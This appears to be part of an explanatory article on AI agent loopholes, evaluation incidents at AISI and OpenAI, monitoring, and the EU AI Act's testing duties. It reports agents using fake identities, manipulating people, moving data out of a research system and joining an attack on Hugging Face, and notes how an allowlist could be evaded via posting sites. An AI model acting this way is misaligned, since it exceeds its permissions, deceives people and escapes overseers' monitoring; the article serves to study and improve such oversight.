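|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

For the other five models combined, the zero-failure bound allows a failure rate of up to about 7%. This bound assumes that the runs were independent and equally likely to fail, which is doubtful because some had faulty prompts.

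AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a research system. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI is introducing real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved in the intended way. OpenAI's published plan doesn't include a comparable check, although impossible tasks contributed heavily to its own incident.

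A tester who asked what the instructions did not forbid would probably have noticed the gap, because manipulating people is a common way to break into computer systems. A small, verified program that checked every outgoing request against a list of approved sites, much as Cedar checks tool calls, could also have blocked most of these actions. But the list would need testing, because agents could still contact people through any approved site that lets them post messages.

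### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Providers can use the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security lists several acceptable evaluation methods, including red teaming and other adversarial testing, benchmarks, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, since this kind of testing is the most likely to reveal a loophole nobody has described. In many cases, outside evaluators must take part.

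Neither Article 55 nor the code requires a formal proof, and no other AI law appears to. Some technical standards come closer, such as Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure computer products. It calls for formal methods at its highest assurance level, but vendors don't seek that level for most products. Since nobody has published a safety proof for an entire commercial language model, a law requiring one would effectively ban such models.

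A duty to test can also have loopholes. A provider could run a weak search, document it carefully and report that it found nothing. The phrase "state of the art" is meant to prevent this, but it sets no minimum for how hard the tester must look.

Article 55 may have a gap in coverage, as Local Law 144 does. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it is doubtful whether the duty to test applied. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, was publicly available.

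### Which failures become public

A case report exists only if somebody notices a failure and decides to publish it. AISI noticed its incident because one agent moved data in an unusual way, not because anyone had detected the fake identities. An agent that did the same things through ordinary traffic might have escaped attention, so AISI is re-examining past evaluations. In New York, state auditors found 17 potential breaches where the city agency had found one.

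Successful exploits are especially easy to miss because a developer has more reason to question a coding test when a model fails it than when the model passes and gets a better score. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent over-strict specifications relative to loopholes.

The organisation involved also controls much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI set the dates that the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack could cover, agreed its questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that no unexplained removal affected their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting decisions. They had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the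 analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

Loopholes that testing or formal verification catches early rarely become case reports. Suppose red teaming finds 95 of the 100 loopholes in a company's systems before release, and the other five cause incidents. The public record will contain only the five that red teaming missed. If the company had also used formal verification, outsiders couldn't tell from those five incidents which method had caught more loopholes.

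Reports would be more useful if they gave the number of runs or systems examined as well as the number of failures. AISI gave both, so readers can calculate a failure rate for each model. OpenAI disclosed only that it had launched tens of thousands of agents, so nobody outside the company can calculate precisely what share of them joined the attack.
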